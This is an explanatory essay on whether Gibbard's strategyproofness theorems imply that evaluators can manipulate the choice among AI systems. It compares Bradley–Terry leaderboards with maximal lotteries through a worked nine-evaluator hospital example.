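# Does Gibbard's random-dictatorship theorem mean that evaluators can manipulate the choice among AI systems?

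## How panels of evaluators choose among AI systems

Much of the evaluation of AI systems relies on comparisons, in which an evaluator (a person, an organisation or another AI model) reports which of two systems gave the better answer to the same prompt. A fixed procedure then turns these reports into a ranking or a choice. This approach suits tasks that have no answer key, such as writing or giving advice. Voting theorists have studied procedures of this kind since the eighteenth century, with voters in place of evaluators and candidates in place of AI systems. They have long worried that a voter may get a result she prefers by casting a ballot that doesn't match her opinion, and the same worry applies to evaluators.

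Suppose a hospital wants to deploy one of three models, A, B and C, to draft letters to patients, and asks nine evaluators to try all three. Four rank A first, B second and C third. Three rank C first, then A, then B. The last two rank B first, then C, then A. If one of these last two can guess what the other eight will report, can she get a result she prefers by reporting something she doesn't believe? A theorem in Gibbard's *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977) seems to bear directly on this question. Gibbard proved that with three or more options, any rule that never rewards a false ballot and never picks a unanimously rejected option amounts to drawing one voter by lot and letting her decide. How much this matters for the hospital depends first on how it turns the nine evaluators' opinions into a choice.

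Panels of about this size exist. In *Performance of large language models in delivering accurate and comprehensible patient information*, six raters judged six models' answers to 50 queries about heart disease, and each named the model they preferred for each query. Gemini got 131 of the 300 votes and DeepSeek got 9. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, medical evaluators compared GPT-4o, MedS and MedM two at a time. The organisation that ran the test employed these evaluators, and partly for that reason it hid the source of each answer and shuffled the order.

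### Margins, winners and cycles

A pairwise comparison is a report that one model is better than another. A ranking of three models contains three such comparisons, so the hospital's panel supplies 27. For any two models, the margin is the number of evaluators who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. Seven evaluators put A above B and two put B above A, so A's margin over B is +5. The margin matrix collects all of these, with each row showing one model's margins over the models in the columns:

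| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | +5 | −1 |
| **B** | −5 | 0 | +3 |
| **C** | +1 | −3 | 0 |

A model with a positive margin over every other model is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who worked on the problem in the eighteenth century. This panel has no Condorcet winner, because A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A by a single vote. This pattern is called a majority cycle, and for every model in it, a majority prefers some other model. Each of the nine evaluators has a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only when the rankings are combined.

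On leaderboards, far more people vote on some pairs of systems than on others. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore divide each pair's margin by its number of comparisons, so that every entry lies between −1 and 1. They enter a zero for any pair that nobody has compared.

### The Bradley–Terry ranking

Most public leaderboards turn comparisons into a ranking with a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each AI system has a single strength score r, and the probability that system i beats system j is 1/(1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)), so only the difference between the two scores matters. Software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. LMArena, which ranks models on votes from the public, has released the package that does this for all its leaderboards. Before publishing the scores, LMArena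 normally multiplies them by 400 and adds 1000, which makes them look like chess ratings without changing the ranking. *DSArena* (2026), a leaderboard for AI systems that analyse data, uses the same basic model but corrects for the position in which an answer appeared.

The formula does not account for who is judging, as *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) points out. This is harmless if evaluators share one standard and differ only by noise. If they really disagree, fitting the scores amounts to running an election under a rule that resembles the Borda count, an old voting rule in which an option earns one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the two produce the same order when evaluators compare every pair equally often. At the best fit, each model's average predicted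 win rate must equal its average observed win rate, because otherwise a small change in its score would improve the fit. The predicted rate rises with the score, so the scores rank models by observed win rate, which is also the Borda order.

At the hospital, A wins 11 of its 18 comparisons while B and C win 8 each, so A comes first. The fitted scores imply that A beats C about 61% of the time, but five of the nine evaluators prefer C.

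A Bradley–Terry ranking can also fail to put a Condorcet winner first, which is perhaps harder to excuse than its misfit with a cycle, since cycles are hard for any ranking. *Rolling the Dice* (Brandt, 2017) has a five-voter example in which the Borda count does this, and the example is easy to extend to nine voters. If five evaluators rank the models A, B, C and the other four rank them B, C, A, then A beats each rival by five votes to four. But B tops the Bradley–Terry ranking because it wins 13 of its 18 comparisons, including all nine against C, while A wins only 10.

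Some people won't call this a mistake, since four evaluators rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda-style rules favour the compromise that no group strongly objects to. A hospital might reasonably want such a compromise, but it can't also have a rule that always follows the majority when one model beats all the others, because that rule will sometimes select a model that nearly half the panel likes least.

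### The maximal lottery

The other approach uses the whole margin matrix instead of a single score. Germain Kreweras proposed it in the 1960s, and Fishburn (1984) arrived at it independently and worked it out in detail in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*. It outputs a lottery, which is a probability distribution over the candidate models.

The lottery is defined by a game in which two players each name a model in secret. The first player's score is the margin of her model over her opponent's, and the opponent's score is the negative of that. The game is therefore zero-sum, and it is symmetric because both players have the same options. When the models form a cycle, mixing is better than always naming the same model, because the opponent can name the one that beats it, as in rock-paper-scissors. A maximal lottery is a maximin strategy of this game, which is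 a mixture whose worst expected score against any opposing strategy is as high as possible. By symmetry, that worst score is zero. If M is the margin matrix, a lottery p is maximal if pᵀMq ≥ 0 for every lottery q, meaning that no other lottery beats it in expected margin.

For the hospital, the lottery picks A with probability 3/9, B with probability 1/9 and C with probability 5/9. Against an opponent who always names A, it picks B one time in nine and loses by five votes, and it picks C five times in nine and wins by one, so its expected margin is zero. The same is true against an opponent who always names B or always names C. C gets the largest share, even though A tops the Bradley–Terry ranking, because it takes five parts of C to balance each part of B. C beats A by only one vote, while B loses to A by five.

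John von Neumann's minimax theorem for zero-sum games implies that a maximal lottery always exists. Brandt notes that it is unique whenever an odd number of evaluators submit rankings without ties. Computing it means finding non-negative numbers that add up to one and satisfy one inequality per model. This is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even with many candidates.

### Why researchers propose it for AI evaluation

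With the five-against-four panel, the lottery gives A probability one. It does the same for any Condorcet winner, a property called Condorcet consistency, so chance matters only when there are cycles or ties. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) compared nine voting rules for evaluating AI agents. They looked for Condorcet consistency and two other properties. Clone consistency means that near-duplicates of an agent don't affect the result, and population consistency means that two sets of votes that separately favour the same winner still favour it when pooled. Of the nine rules, only maximal lotteries had all three properties. No rule without chance can have both Condorcet consistency and population consistency. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) proved that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic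 rule with both population consistency and a strong form of clone consistency.

Clones are a bigger problem here than in politics because a developer can release several nearly identical versions of one model. Suppose C's developer enters two exact copies of C in the hospital's test, and a comparison between identical models counts as half a win for each. Although no evaluator has changed her mind, B now wins 20 of its 36 comparisons against A's 19 and takes over first place in the Bradley–Terry ranking, because B does better against C than A does and there are now more copies of C. Under the maximal lottery, A's probability stays at 3/9 and B's at 1/9, while the three versions of C share 5/9. Lanctot and colleagues demonstrate a related distortion in Elo, the chess rating system, which uses the same kind of formula. In their example, one agent beats another 90% of the time, but ten copies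 of a third agent lower the predicted rate to 63%.

The protection covers only exact clones, and real releases are nearly always approximate ones. Halpern and colleagues report that an approximate clone can still shift the lottery, however close the approximation.

A Bradley–Terry fit places the models on a single line even when preferences form a cycle, whereas a maximal lottery needs only the margins and does not assume that preferences are transitive (that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C). Khalaf and colleagues give this as a main reason for using lotteries on language models, for which they cite several findings of non-transitive preferences.

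The two proposals use different kinds of voters, which matters a good deal for manipulation. In Lanctot and colleagues' framework, the voters are mostly tasks, such as 54 Atari games that each rank eight game-playing agents by score. Khalaf and colleagues work with votes cast by people, who, unlike Atari games, may well have a stake in which system wins.

Khalaf and colleagues also find a weakness, which they illustrate with two groups of users, English and Spanish speakers, and three models. Both groups prefer model 1 to model 2, and model 2 to model 3, by a margin of 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. But English speakers prefer model 1 to model 3 by 0.6, while Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to model 1 by the same amount. When the votes are pooled, model 1 wins with certainty as long as English speakers are in the majority. If their share falls just below half, model 1's chance drops to about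 one in two, and model 3 gets nearly all the rest. Khalaf and colleagues respond with "robust lotteries", which maximise the worst-case result over a range of population mixes. They are concerned with shifting populations, but a would-be manipulator would also hope for a jump like this. At the hospital, one evaluator who switched from preferring C over A to preferring A over C would raise A's chance from one in three to certainty, though this doesn't show that any evaluator would want to do so.

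### What the probabilities can mean

A hospital that receives probabilities of 3/9, 1/9 and 5/9 for three AI systems must still decide how to use them. It could draw once and deploy the system drawn. Brandl and colleagues accept that many people would object to deciding a high-stakes political election this way. They think lotteries suit small, frequent decisions, where luck evens out. An evaluator who dislikes risk may prefer a certain outcome to a lottery with better odds.

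The hospital could instead split the work, sending a third of its letters to A, a ninth to B and the rest to C. Brandt allows the probabilities to be read this way, as shares of time or money, and so do Brandl and colleagues. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) applies a similar idea to training. With cyclic preferences over three colours, its method produced a language model that answered with each colour about a third of the time.

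A third use ignores the exact probabilities and keeps every model that has a positive probability in some maximal lottery. Theorists call these models the bipartisan set, and Khalaf and colleagues treat them as a "top tier". This method eliminates none of the hospital's three models. It is more useful when there are many options. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with up to 30 options in which fewer than four, on average, had any chance of selection.

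An evaluator's aim depends on which of these readings applies. If the hospital draws once or splits its letters, any shift in the probabilities can matter to her, but if it only publishes a top tier, she gains nothing from a misreport that leaves the same models in that tier.

### Misreports, strategyproof rules and random dictatorships

A misreport is a comparison or ranking that differs from what the evaluator prefers. Her true ranking isn't enough to tell whether a misreport would benefit her, because it doesn't show which lotteries over the models she prefers. An evaluator who ranks C first, A second and B last might or might not give up a certain A for an even chance of C or B. Lotteries are usually compared by expected utility, which multiplies the value she places on each model by the probability that it is chosen and adds up the results.

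A selection rule is strategyproof if no evaluator can raise her expected utility by misreporting her ranking, whatever the others report and whatever utilities fit her true ranking. This standard is strict. Brandt observes that a rule can fail it because of one contrived and highly unlikely set of utilities.

Ex post efficiency is a much weaker condition. A rule satisfies it if it never chooses a model that every evaluator ranks below the same other model. In the five-against-four panel, everyone prefers B to C, so the rule must give C no chance. Fishburn showed that maximal lotteries satisfy this condition.

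A random dictatorship draws one evaluator, with probabilities fixed in advance, and deploys the model she ranks first. If all nine evaluators at the hospital have an equal chance of being drawn, A is chosen with probability 4/9, B with 2/9 and C with 3/9. An evaluator's ballot matters only if she is drawn, and then her first choice is deployed, so she has no reason to rank anything but her favourite first. A maximal lottery, by contrast, gives B no chance in the five-against-four panel, where an equal draw would give it a 4/9 chance.

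## What Gibbard's theorems prove

Gibbard proved one theorem in 1973 for voting rules that don't use chance, and another in 1977 for rules that may use a lottery. The 1977 theorem covers maximal lotteries. The 1973 theorem is simpler and applies when a hospital deploys whichever model tops a Bradley–Terry ranking.

### Rules without chance

In 1961 Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured that no voting system can rule out strategic voting. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved them right for all significant systems in which chance plays no role. Satterthwaite (1974; journal version 1975) reached the same result independently in *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions*, and it is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

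Gibbard's 1973 theorem concerns rules that collect a ranking from each voter and name one winner without using chance. If at least three options can win, and no voter can ever do better by submitting a false ranking, the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular voter always gets her favourite among the options that can win.

If there are only two models, the hospital can hold a majority vote, and an evaluator can lie only by voting for the model she likes less, which can't help her. Lying can help once there are three. Suppose the hospital deploys the model with the most first places and settles ties in favour of C, because C is cheapest. On the nine honest rankings A wins, with four first places to C's three and B's two. Two of the evaluators rank B first, C second and A last. If one of them puts C first instead, A and C tie with four first places each, so the hospital deploys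 C, and she gets her second choice instead of her last.

If the hospital tossed a coin to break the tie, she would still gain, since she prefers an even chance of C or A to a certain A. But the outcome would then be a lottery, which the 1973 theorem doesn't cover. Gibbard argued at the time that it makes no sense to ask whether a rule with ties is manipulable until someone specifies how to break them. If chance breaks them, the rule produces lotteries, and he studied such rules in 1977.

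Changing the ballot doesn't avoid the problem either. Gibbard's 1973 proof relies on a more general result about game forms, which are games with the players' utilities left out. If a game form has at least three possible outcomes and no dictator, it can't guarantee every player a dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the others do) for all the utilities she might have. A hospital that asked evaluators to mark AI systems out of ten would also be using a game form. With three possible winners and no dictator, some evaluator would sometimes have to guess the others' marks before choosing her own.

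### Ballots, lotteries and utilities

The 1977 paper is about what Gibbard calls decision schemes. Each voter ranks a finite list of options without ties, and the scheme uses those rankings to assign every option a probability. Chance can enter in any way, so a maximal lottery is a decision scheme, and so is a rule that picks a shortlist by vote and then draws lots. A rule without chance also counts, because it gives one option a probability of one.

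To define a successful lie, Gibbard gives each voter a utility scale, which is a number for each option. A scale U fits a ranking if U(x) > U(y) exactly when the ranking puts x above y. Write P for a full set of rankings, one per voter, and d(P) for the lottery that the scheme d produces from it. The scheme is manipulable if there are a set of rankings P, a voter k, a scale U that fits k's ranking in P, and a set P′ that differs from P only in k's ranking, such that

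U(d(P′)) > U(d(P)),

where the utility of a lottery is its expected utility. If no such combination exists, the scheme is strategyproof.

The scale has to be part of the definition because the same lie can help one voter and hurt another who has the same ranking. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, has a small example with three evaluators, who rank the models A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. The rule in the example gives each model one chance in three. If the first evaluator reports B, A, C instead, the rule picks B for certain. Whether she likes this depends on how close B comes to A in her eyes:

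| Her values for A, B, C | Expected utility if honest | Expected utility after the lie |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 0 | 4/3 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 0 | 5/3 | 2 |

All three rows fit the ranking A, B, C, but the lie helps the evaluator only in the last. That one row is enough to make the rule manipulable under Gibbard's definition.

Later authors often define strategyproofness in terms of stochastic dominance. One lottery dominates another if, for every model x, it is at least as likely to deliver x or something the evaluator likes better. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015) explain in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* that this is the same as having at least as much expected utility on every utility scale that fits her ranking. A strategyproof rule must therefore give an honest evaluator a lottery that dominates every lottery she could get by lying.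 In Lederer's example, honesty gives her a better chance of A (1/3 against 0) but a worse chance of getting at least B (2/3 against 1). Neither lottery dominates the other, so the rule is not strategyproof.

The standard is strict partly because the hospital collects rankings but not utilities. It can't tell which row of the table applies, so only a guarantee that covers every row needs no further assumptions. Lederer thinks this is more than many practical settings need, since some utility scales may be implausible for the options at hand.

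### Three schemes that never reward a lie

Strategyproof schemes do exist. Gibbard gives three examples, which he calls unattractive.

One way to choose among the options is to put all the ballots in a hat, draw one, and pick the option ranked first on it. This is a random dictatorship in which each voter has an equal chance of deciding the outcome.

Another method is to draw two options at random and use the ballots to decide between them by majority. At the hospital, each pair of models has a 1/3 chance of being drawn. Because the majorities form a cycle, each model wins with probability 1/3. An evaluator who lies about A and B can change the result only if the hospital draws that pair and her vote swings it, and then her lie replaces the model she prefers with the other one. Gibbard points out that this scheme seems to refute the economist Richard Zeckhauser's 1973 conclusion that only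 variants of the random dictator would get people to vote honestly.

A drawback of the random pair is that the hospital will draw B and C a third of the time and deploy one of them, even if all nine evaluators rank A first.

Gibbard's remaining example tosses a coin to decide between these two procedures. At the hospital this gives A a probability of 7/18, B 5/18 and C 6/18. No evaluator can influence the coin, and honesty is best whichever way it lands, so the combination is also strategyproof. The same reasoning applies to a coin with any bias, or to a die that chooses among three or more strategyproof procedures, as long as the ballots don't affect the odds.

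### Why nothing else is strategyproof

Gibbard's main theorem is that every strategyproof scheme is much like these examples. He calls a scheme unilateral if only one voter's ballot can affect the outcome, and duple if only two options can ever win. Every strategyproof decision scheme is a probability mixture of schemes that are each unilateral or duple. In effect, it first selects a voter or a pair of options at random, with odds that no ballot can change. Then either that voter's ballot alone determines the result, or the voters decide between the two options.

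The proof starts with the smallest possible lie, in which an evaluator who ranks model x immediately above model y swaps the two in her report. Under a strategyproof scheme, this swap can only move probability from x to y or change nothing, because she would gain by lying if it moved probability from y to x. The swap also can't change any third model's probability, though proving this takes a little more work.

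Take the top part of an evaluator's ranking, say her first two models. Gibbard calls a scheme localized if reshuffling the models inside such a top part never changes their total probability. Suppose a scheme isn't localized, and some reshuffle raises the total by an amount ε. Then consider an evaluator who values every model in the top part at about 1 and every other model at about 0. Her expected utility is roughly the probability that something from the top part wins, so she gains about ε by reshuffling. A scale like this always fits her ranking, because fitting only constrains the order of the values and they can be as close together as one likes. (If the reshuffle lowers the total, someone whose true ranking is the reshuffled one gains by undoing it.)

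An evaluator can turn her true ranking into any false one through a series of swaps between neighbours, each of which lifts a model above one she really prefers. If each swap can only move probability from a better model to a worse one, the whole series can't help her.

Gibbard then shows that when an evaluator swaps x and y, the other ballots affect the result only through how each of them ranks x against y. The amount of probability that moves is the sum of two terms, one set by her own ranking alone and the other by how the whole panel divides over x and y. Adding up the terms that depend on a single ranking gives one unilateral scheme per evaluator, and adding up the terms that depend on the division over a pair gives one duple scheme per pair. Any probability that a model keeps even when everybody ranks it last is a constant, which is trivially unilateral.

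The converse needs a qualification, since an evaluator can gain by lying under some unilateral schemes. If a rule always deployed a certain evaluator's second choice, it would be unilateral, and she could get her favourite by ranking it second. Gibbard's full statement therefore requires that each part of the mixture be localized and that moving a model up a ballot never lower its probability. With those conditions, the converse also holds.

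The older theorem follows as a special case. A rule without chance gives every option a probability of zero or one. If such a rule is a mixture, each part must give the same result as the whole rule on every set of ballots, because otherwise some probability would fall between zero and one. So the rule is unilateral or duple. If three or more options can win, it isn't duple, so a single voter's ballot decides the outcome. Because the rule is strategyproof, it must then select the option she likes best among those that can win.

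### From mixtures to random dictatorships

Mixtures of this kind can still make poor choices. The random pair, for example, can pick another model even when everyone agrees on A. Gibbard's first corollary, which he credits to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein, adds the requirement of ex post efficiency, which means that a model has no chance of being chosen if everyone prefers the same alternative to it. With three or more models, the only strategyproof schemes that meet this requirement are random dictatorships.

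We can write the scheme as a mixture in which every part has a positive weight. If the mixture gives a model zero probability, then every part must also give it zero probability, because probabilities can't be negative and so one part can't cancel out another.

Suppose one of the parts is duple, and only B and C can win under it. If everyone on the panel ranks A first, ex post efficiency requires B and C to have zero probability of winning. But the duple part must give all its probability to B and C, so the scheme can't contain such a part. This argument requires a third model, because with only two there would be nothing to rank above the pair.

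The remaining parts are unilateral, meaning each depends on only one evaluator's ballot. Suppose one part depends on evaluator k, who ranks A first. If we change every other ballot to match hers, the whole panel prefers A to each of the other models. The scheme must then give those models zero probability, so this part picks A. Since the part ignores everyone except k, it must also have picked A before the other ballots changed. The same is true of any other model she might rank first, so k is a dictator within this part. The scheme as a whole therefore picks a dictator at random with fixed probabilities.

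Both steps use only panels in which every evaluator has the same first choice. It is therefore enough to require that a model wins for certain if every evaluator ranks it first, which is a weaker condition than ex post efficiency. Lederer states the result in this form. If the rule must also treat all evaluators alike, the only rule left is to draw one ballot at random, with equal odds for each.

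Gibbard's second corollary requires efficiency before the draw as well as after it. Suppose four evaluators value A at 1, B at 0.8 and C at 0, and the other five value C at 1, B at 0.8 and A at 0. If each evaluator is equally likely to be the dictator, A wins with probability 4/9 and C with probability 5/9. The first group's expected utility is about 0.44 and the second group's about 0.56. B never wins, but it would give everyone 0.8, so all nine would prefer it to the draw. Gibbard shows that an example like this exists whenever two or more voters have some chance of being the dictator, since one can always make the compromise option valuable enough to both sides. A strategyproof scheme that is always efficient before the draw must therefore be a dictatorship, in which one voter decides every time.

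Efficiency before the draw is a demanding requirement for a rule that uses only rankings. The nine evaluators could have submitted the same ballots while valuing B at 0.1, and then none of them would have preferred B to the draw. A milder requirement is that no other lottery should be better for everyone on every scale that fits their rankings. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022) notes that random dictatorships meet this requirement. For evaluation panels, the first corollary is more useful than the second, because few people would defend a rule that might deploy a model everyone considers worse than another on the list.

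### Applying the result to maximal lotteries

To bring maximal lotteries under the first corollary, one has to check that they are ex post efficient and that they aren't random dictatorships.

Fishburn established that maximal lotteries are efficient. A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats. Suppose every evaluator prefers B to C. Anyone who prefers C to some other model then prefers B to it too, so B does at least as well as C against every other model, and B also beats C. If a lottery gave C any chance, moving that chance to B would produce a lottery that beats it, so a maximal lottery gives C no chance.

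A maximal lottery is not a random dictatorship, whatever chance each evaluator has of being drawn. In the earlier panel, where five evaluators rank A first and four rank B first, the maximal lottery is certain to pick A. A random dictatorship would do the same only if none of the four B supporters could be drawn. But the maximal lottery picks the majority's favorite whichever four of the nine evaluators are in the minority, so a random dictatorship that always matched it could give no evaluator any chance of being drawn. That is impossible because the chances must add up to one.

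Maximal lotteries are therefore manipulable whenever there are at least three models and three evaluators. With an even number of evaluators, there can be several maximal lotteries, although Brandl and colleagues show that such cases are negligible among all possible distributions of preferences. The hospital would then need a rule for choosing among the lotteries, but both halves of the argument hold whichever rule it adopts.

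The proof of the main theorem also shows where to look for opportunities for manipulation. At the hospital, if one of the three evaluators who rank the models C, A, B swaps her top two, A wins outright, and the joint probability of C and A rises from 8/9 to 1. Because the swap changes that joint probability, the lottery isn't localized. The swap benefits an evaluator who finds C and A nearly equal and B much worse.

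The argument about the five and the four applies beyond maximal lotteries to any rule that always deploys a model ranked first by more than half the panel, so every such rule is manipulable. Random dictatorship avoids this by not guaranteeing that a majority's first choice is deployed. Brandt and colleagues give an example with five evaluators, three of whom rank A first while the other two rank it second. Drawing one evaluator with equal probability gives A only a 3/5 chance of being deployed.

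The Bradley–Terry ranking can also be manipulated. Suppose the evaluators submit full rankings and the hospital deploys the top model, using a fixed order to break ties. Chance then plays no part, any of the three models can win and no evaluator is a dictator, so by the 1973 theorem some evaluator can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking. A hospital that switches from a leaderboard to maximal lotteries replaces one manipulable rule with another, and Gibbard's theorems give no reason to think the new one is worse.

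### How little "manipulable" asserts

A scheme is strategyproof only if no evaluator can gain by lying in any possible case, so Gibbard counts a scheme as manipulable if even one such gain is logically possible. For maximal lotteries, the theorem guarantees that there is at least one set of reports in which an evaluator, with some utilities that fit her true ranking, would raise her expected utility by submitting a false one.

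Three models can be ranked in six ways, so nine evaluators can submit 6⁹, or 10,077,696, different sets of rankings. The theorem guarantees an opportunity for manipulation in at least one of them. Maximal lotteries treat all evaluators alike and all models alike, so relabelling that set produces others, and every evaluator has an opportunity in at least one. But these sets could still be a tiny share of the ten million.

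With nine evaluators, one version of a rule that Lederer studies deploys a model outright if at least eight rank it first, and otherwise draws a ballot at random. An evaluator can gain by lying only if seven others rank the same model first, she ranks that model second, and the ninth evaluator ranks her last choice first. Moving her second choice to the top then guarantees that it is deployed. These conditions hold in 82,944 sets of rankings, or about 0.8% of the total. Even then, she gains only if her second choice is closer in value to her first than to her last. This rule still fails Gibbard's test, just as maximal lotteries do, because the test is only pass or fail.

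The size of the gain also doesn't affect whether a rule is manipulable in Gibbard's sense. In Lederer's example with three evaluators, the evaluator who valued the models at 3, 2 and 0 gained a third of a point by lying. If she had valued B at 1.51 instead of 2, she would have gained less than a hundredth of a point, and the rule would have been just as manipulable. A hospital would reasonably worry less about the second case.

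The definition also ignores what the evaluator knows. It holds everyone else's reports fixed and covers any case where a false ranking would have served her better, even if she had no way of working that out in advance. If she guesses wrong about the other reports, a false ranking can leave her worse off. Under the most-first-places rule, an evaluator who ranks C first instead of her favorite, B, because she thinks B has no chance may discover that B was one vote short.

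Leaving knowledge out of the definition makes sense because an evaluator under a strategyproof rule can report what she thinks without trying to find out what the others will do. Lederer points out that manipulable rules reward people for learning how others will vote, which becomes unfair because some voters have far more resources for it than others. This argument for strategyproof rules is stronger where the information is easy to get, but the theorem still doesn't estimate how often evaluators will be able to gain by lying.

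So the theorem does not settle whether either of the hospital's two B supporters can gain by misreporting under the maximal lottery. Their panel is one of the ten million, and answering the question requires calculating with that panel's own margins.

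## Whether the theorems' assumptions hold for evaluation panels

Gibbard's 1977 theorem assumes that voters rank every option without ties, care which option wins, and might hold any ranking. Few panels that compare AI systems meet these assumptions exactly. Evaluators often judge only a few pairs of answers, many have no stake in the result, and some choices involve only two models. The theorem's conclusion still holds under some of these differences, but others remove the problem of manipulation.

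### Comparisons instead of rankings

The hospital asked its nine evaluators to rank three models, but it could have shown them the models two at a time and asked which was better. There are three pairs and two possible answers for each, so an evaluator could respond in eight ways. Six of these match a ranking, and the other two are cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If the hospital also accepted "tie" as an answer, an evaluator could respond in 27 ways, 13 of which match a ranking with ties allowed.

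A maximal lottery can handle all 27, because it needs only the margins. Lanctot and colleagues note that it doesn't require any individual voter's preferences to be complete or transitive. But Gibbard's theorem still applies. When all nine evaluators answer consistently and without ties, the rule works exactly like a rule for rankings. It is ex post efficient and isn't a random dictatorship, so in at least one of these cases an evaluator gains by submitting a false ranking. She can give the same false answers when the hospital accepts all 27 kinds of report, because the extra kinds only add to her options.

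Some evaluators may really have cyclic preferences, perhaps because they compare A and B on tone but B and C on accuracy. Gibbard's definition of a gain doesn't apply to them, since no set of utilities can put A above B, B above C and C above A. Their presence doesn't make the rule strategyproof, because honesty must still be best for every evaluator whose preferences are consistent.

### Evaluators who see only a few pairs

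On a public leaderboard, a visitor may judge one pair of models and leave. Suppose three evaluators judge one pair each, and all of them answer honestly:

| Evaluator | Her full ranking | The pair she judges | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C | A and B | A |
| Second | B, C, A | B and C | B |
| Third | B, C, A | A and C | C |

The answers form a cycle, so the maximal lottery gives each model a one-in-three chance, even though all three evaluators prefer B to C. So a maximal lottery isn't ex post efficient when different people judge different pairs, and the corollary about random dictatorships doesn't apply as it stands.

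The first evaluator can still gain by lying. If she answers B instead of A, B beats both other models and wins for certain. She prefers this to the lottery if she values B more than the average of A and C. So limiting everyone to a single comparison doesn't make the rule strategyproof.

Gibbard's random-pair rule is strategyproof and needs only one comparison from each evaluator, provided the whole panel judges the same pair. A leaderboard that combines answers about many pairs isn't guaranteed to be strategyproof, but it is unclear how strong the incentive to lie would be. The operator usually draws the pairs at random, and a visitor doesn't know which pairs other people saw. A false answer that helps her under one assignment of pairs may hurt her under another, and these effects could largely cancel out. Gibbard also assumes a fixed number of voters, whereas visitors to a leaderboard can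 come back and vote again.

The influence of a single vote also depends on how many times the pair has been compared. Khalaf and colleagues divide each margin by its number of comparisons, so reversing one vote on a pair with 1,000 comparisons changes the entry by only 0.002. With ten comparisons the change is 0.2, and the first vote on a pair moves the entry from 0 to 1 or −1. A manipulator would therefore do best to target new models, which start with few comparisons.

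### Ties

Gibbard shows that his 1977 theorem fails if ballots may contain ties, using a serial dictatorship as the counterexample. At the hospital, the chief physician would always get her first choice. If she ranked several models equally at the top, a deputy (Gibbard's term is "prime henchman") would choose among them, and a fixed list would settle any remaining tie. Nobody can gain by lying under this rule, but it isn't a mixture of unilateral and duple schemes.

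If the rule were such a mixture, it could not have a duple part, because that part would give its two models some probability whatever the ballots were, and the chief can rule out any two models by ranking another one first. It also could not have a part that depended only on someone else's ballot, because that part would sometimes override the chief, which never happens. The whole rule would then have to depend on the chief's ballot alone, but the deputy decides when the chief is indifferent.

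This exception changes little. Gibbard notes that a strategyproof rule that accepts ties must still coincide with a mixture of unilateral and duple schemes whenever no ballot contains a tie. He considers such mixtures so defective that strategyproofness still requires too great a sacrifice. Evaluators can manipulate maximal lotteries with tie-free ballots, so accepting ties doesn't prevent manipulation there. The 1973 theorem on rules without chance holds whether or not ballots may contain ties.

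Ties cause a different problem for random dictatorships, because the evaluator drawn may have two favourites. One repair is to put the evaluators in random order and let each in turn cut the list to the models she likes best among those left. This rule, called random serial dictatorship, is strategyproof and ex post efficient, but Brandl and colleagues give an example in which it serves everyone badly. Four evaluators judge four models:

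- One likes A and C equally, then B, then D.
- One likes B and D equally, then A, then C.
- One ranks them A, D, B, C.
- One ranks them B, C, A, D.

Random serial dictatorship gives A and B a probability of 5/12 each, and C and D 1/12 each. All four evaluators would be better off with a probability of 1/2 each for A and B, for any utilities consistent with their rankings.

Brandl and colleagues proved that with at least four evaluators and four models, no extension of random dictatorship to ties can treat all evaluators and all models alike, avoid this kind of waste and be strategyproof at once. The result holds even for a much weaker form of strategyproofness. A hospital that adopts a random dictatorship to prevent lying must therefore accept some waste or unfairness when evaluators have more than one model tied for first.

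### Scores and other kinds of report

A hospital might also ask for marks out of ten, or for each evaluator's confidence in her answer. The game-form result behind Gibbard's 1973 theorem covers such reports when the rule picks one winner without using chance. Gibbard's *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978) extends the 1977 theorem to cover them when the rule produces a lottery.

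The 1978 paper considers game forms with finitely many players, options and possible reports, in which each combination of reports leads to a lottery over the options. Gibbard proved that if such a game form guarantees every player a dominant strategy, then, setting aside reports that nobody needs to use, it is a probability mixture of unilateral and duple game forms.

An evaluator who gives marks out of ten can show that she finds A only slightly better than B, which she can't do with a ranking. But if the hospital uses this information in a way that goes beyond such a mixture, some evaluator will sometimes lack a dominant strategy. The same applies to an evaluator who judges one pair, since her answer is also a report in Gibbard's sense.

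With marks, though, it is harder to say what counts as a lie. An evaluator who prefers A to B and reports the opposite has misreported, but one who gives A a nine when an eight would have been just as natural hasn't obviously said anything false. Gibbard's result is therefore better understood here as a claim about whether evaluators can choose their marks without guessing what the others will report than as a claim about honesty.

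### Leaderboards and top tiers

Gibbard's theorems are about rules that choose one model or a lottery over models. Many panels instead produce a full ranking or a group of good models.

An evaluator who cares only about first place can treat a full ranking as a choice of one model, so the 1973 theorem applies. Lanctot and colleagues also derive a ranking from maximal lotteries. They compute the lottery, place every model with a positive probability in the first level, and repeat with the remaining models to fill the next levels. On AgentBench, which tests language models on eight tasks such as using a database and shopping online, GPT-4 was alone in the first level, while ChatGLM and text-bison-001 shared the seventh, with probabilities of 0.56 and 0.43. The first round is an ordinary maximal lottery, so an evaluator who cares about first place can sometimes gain by misreporting here too.

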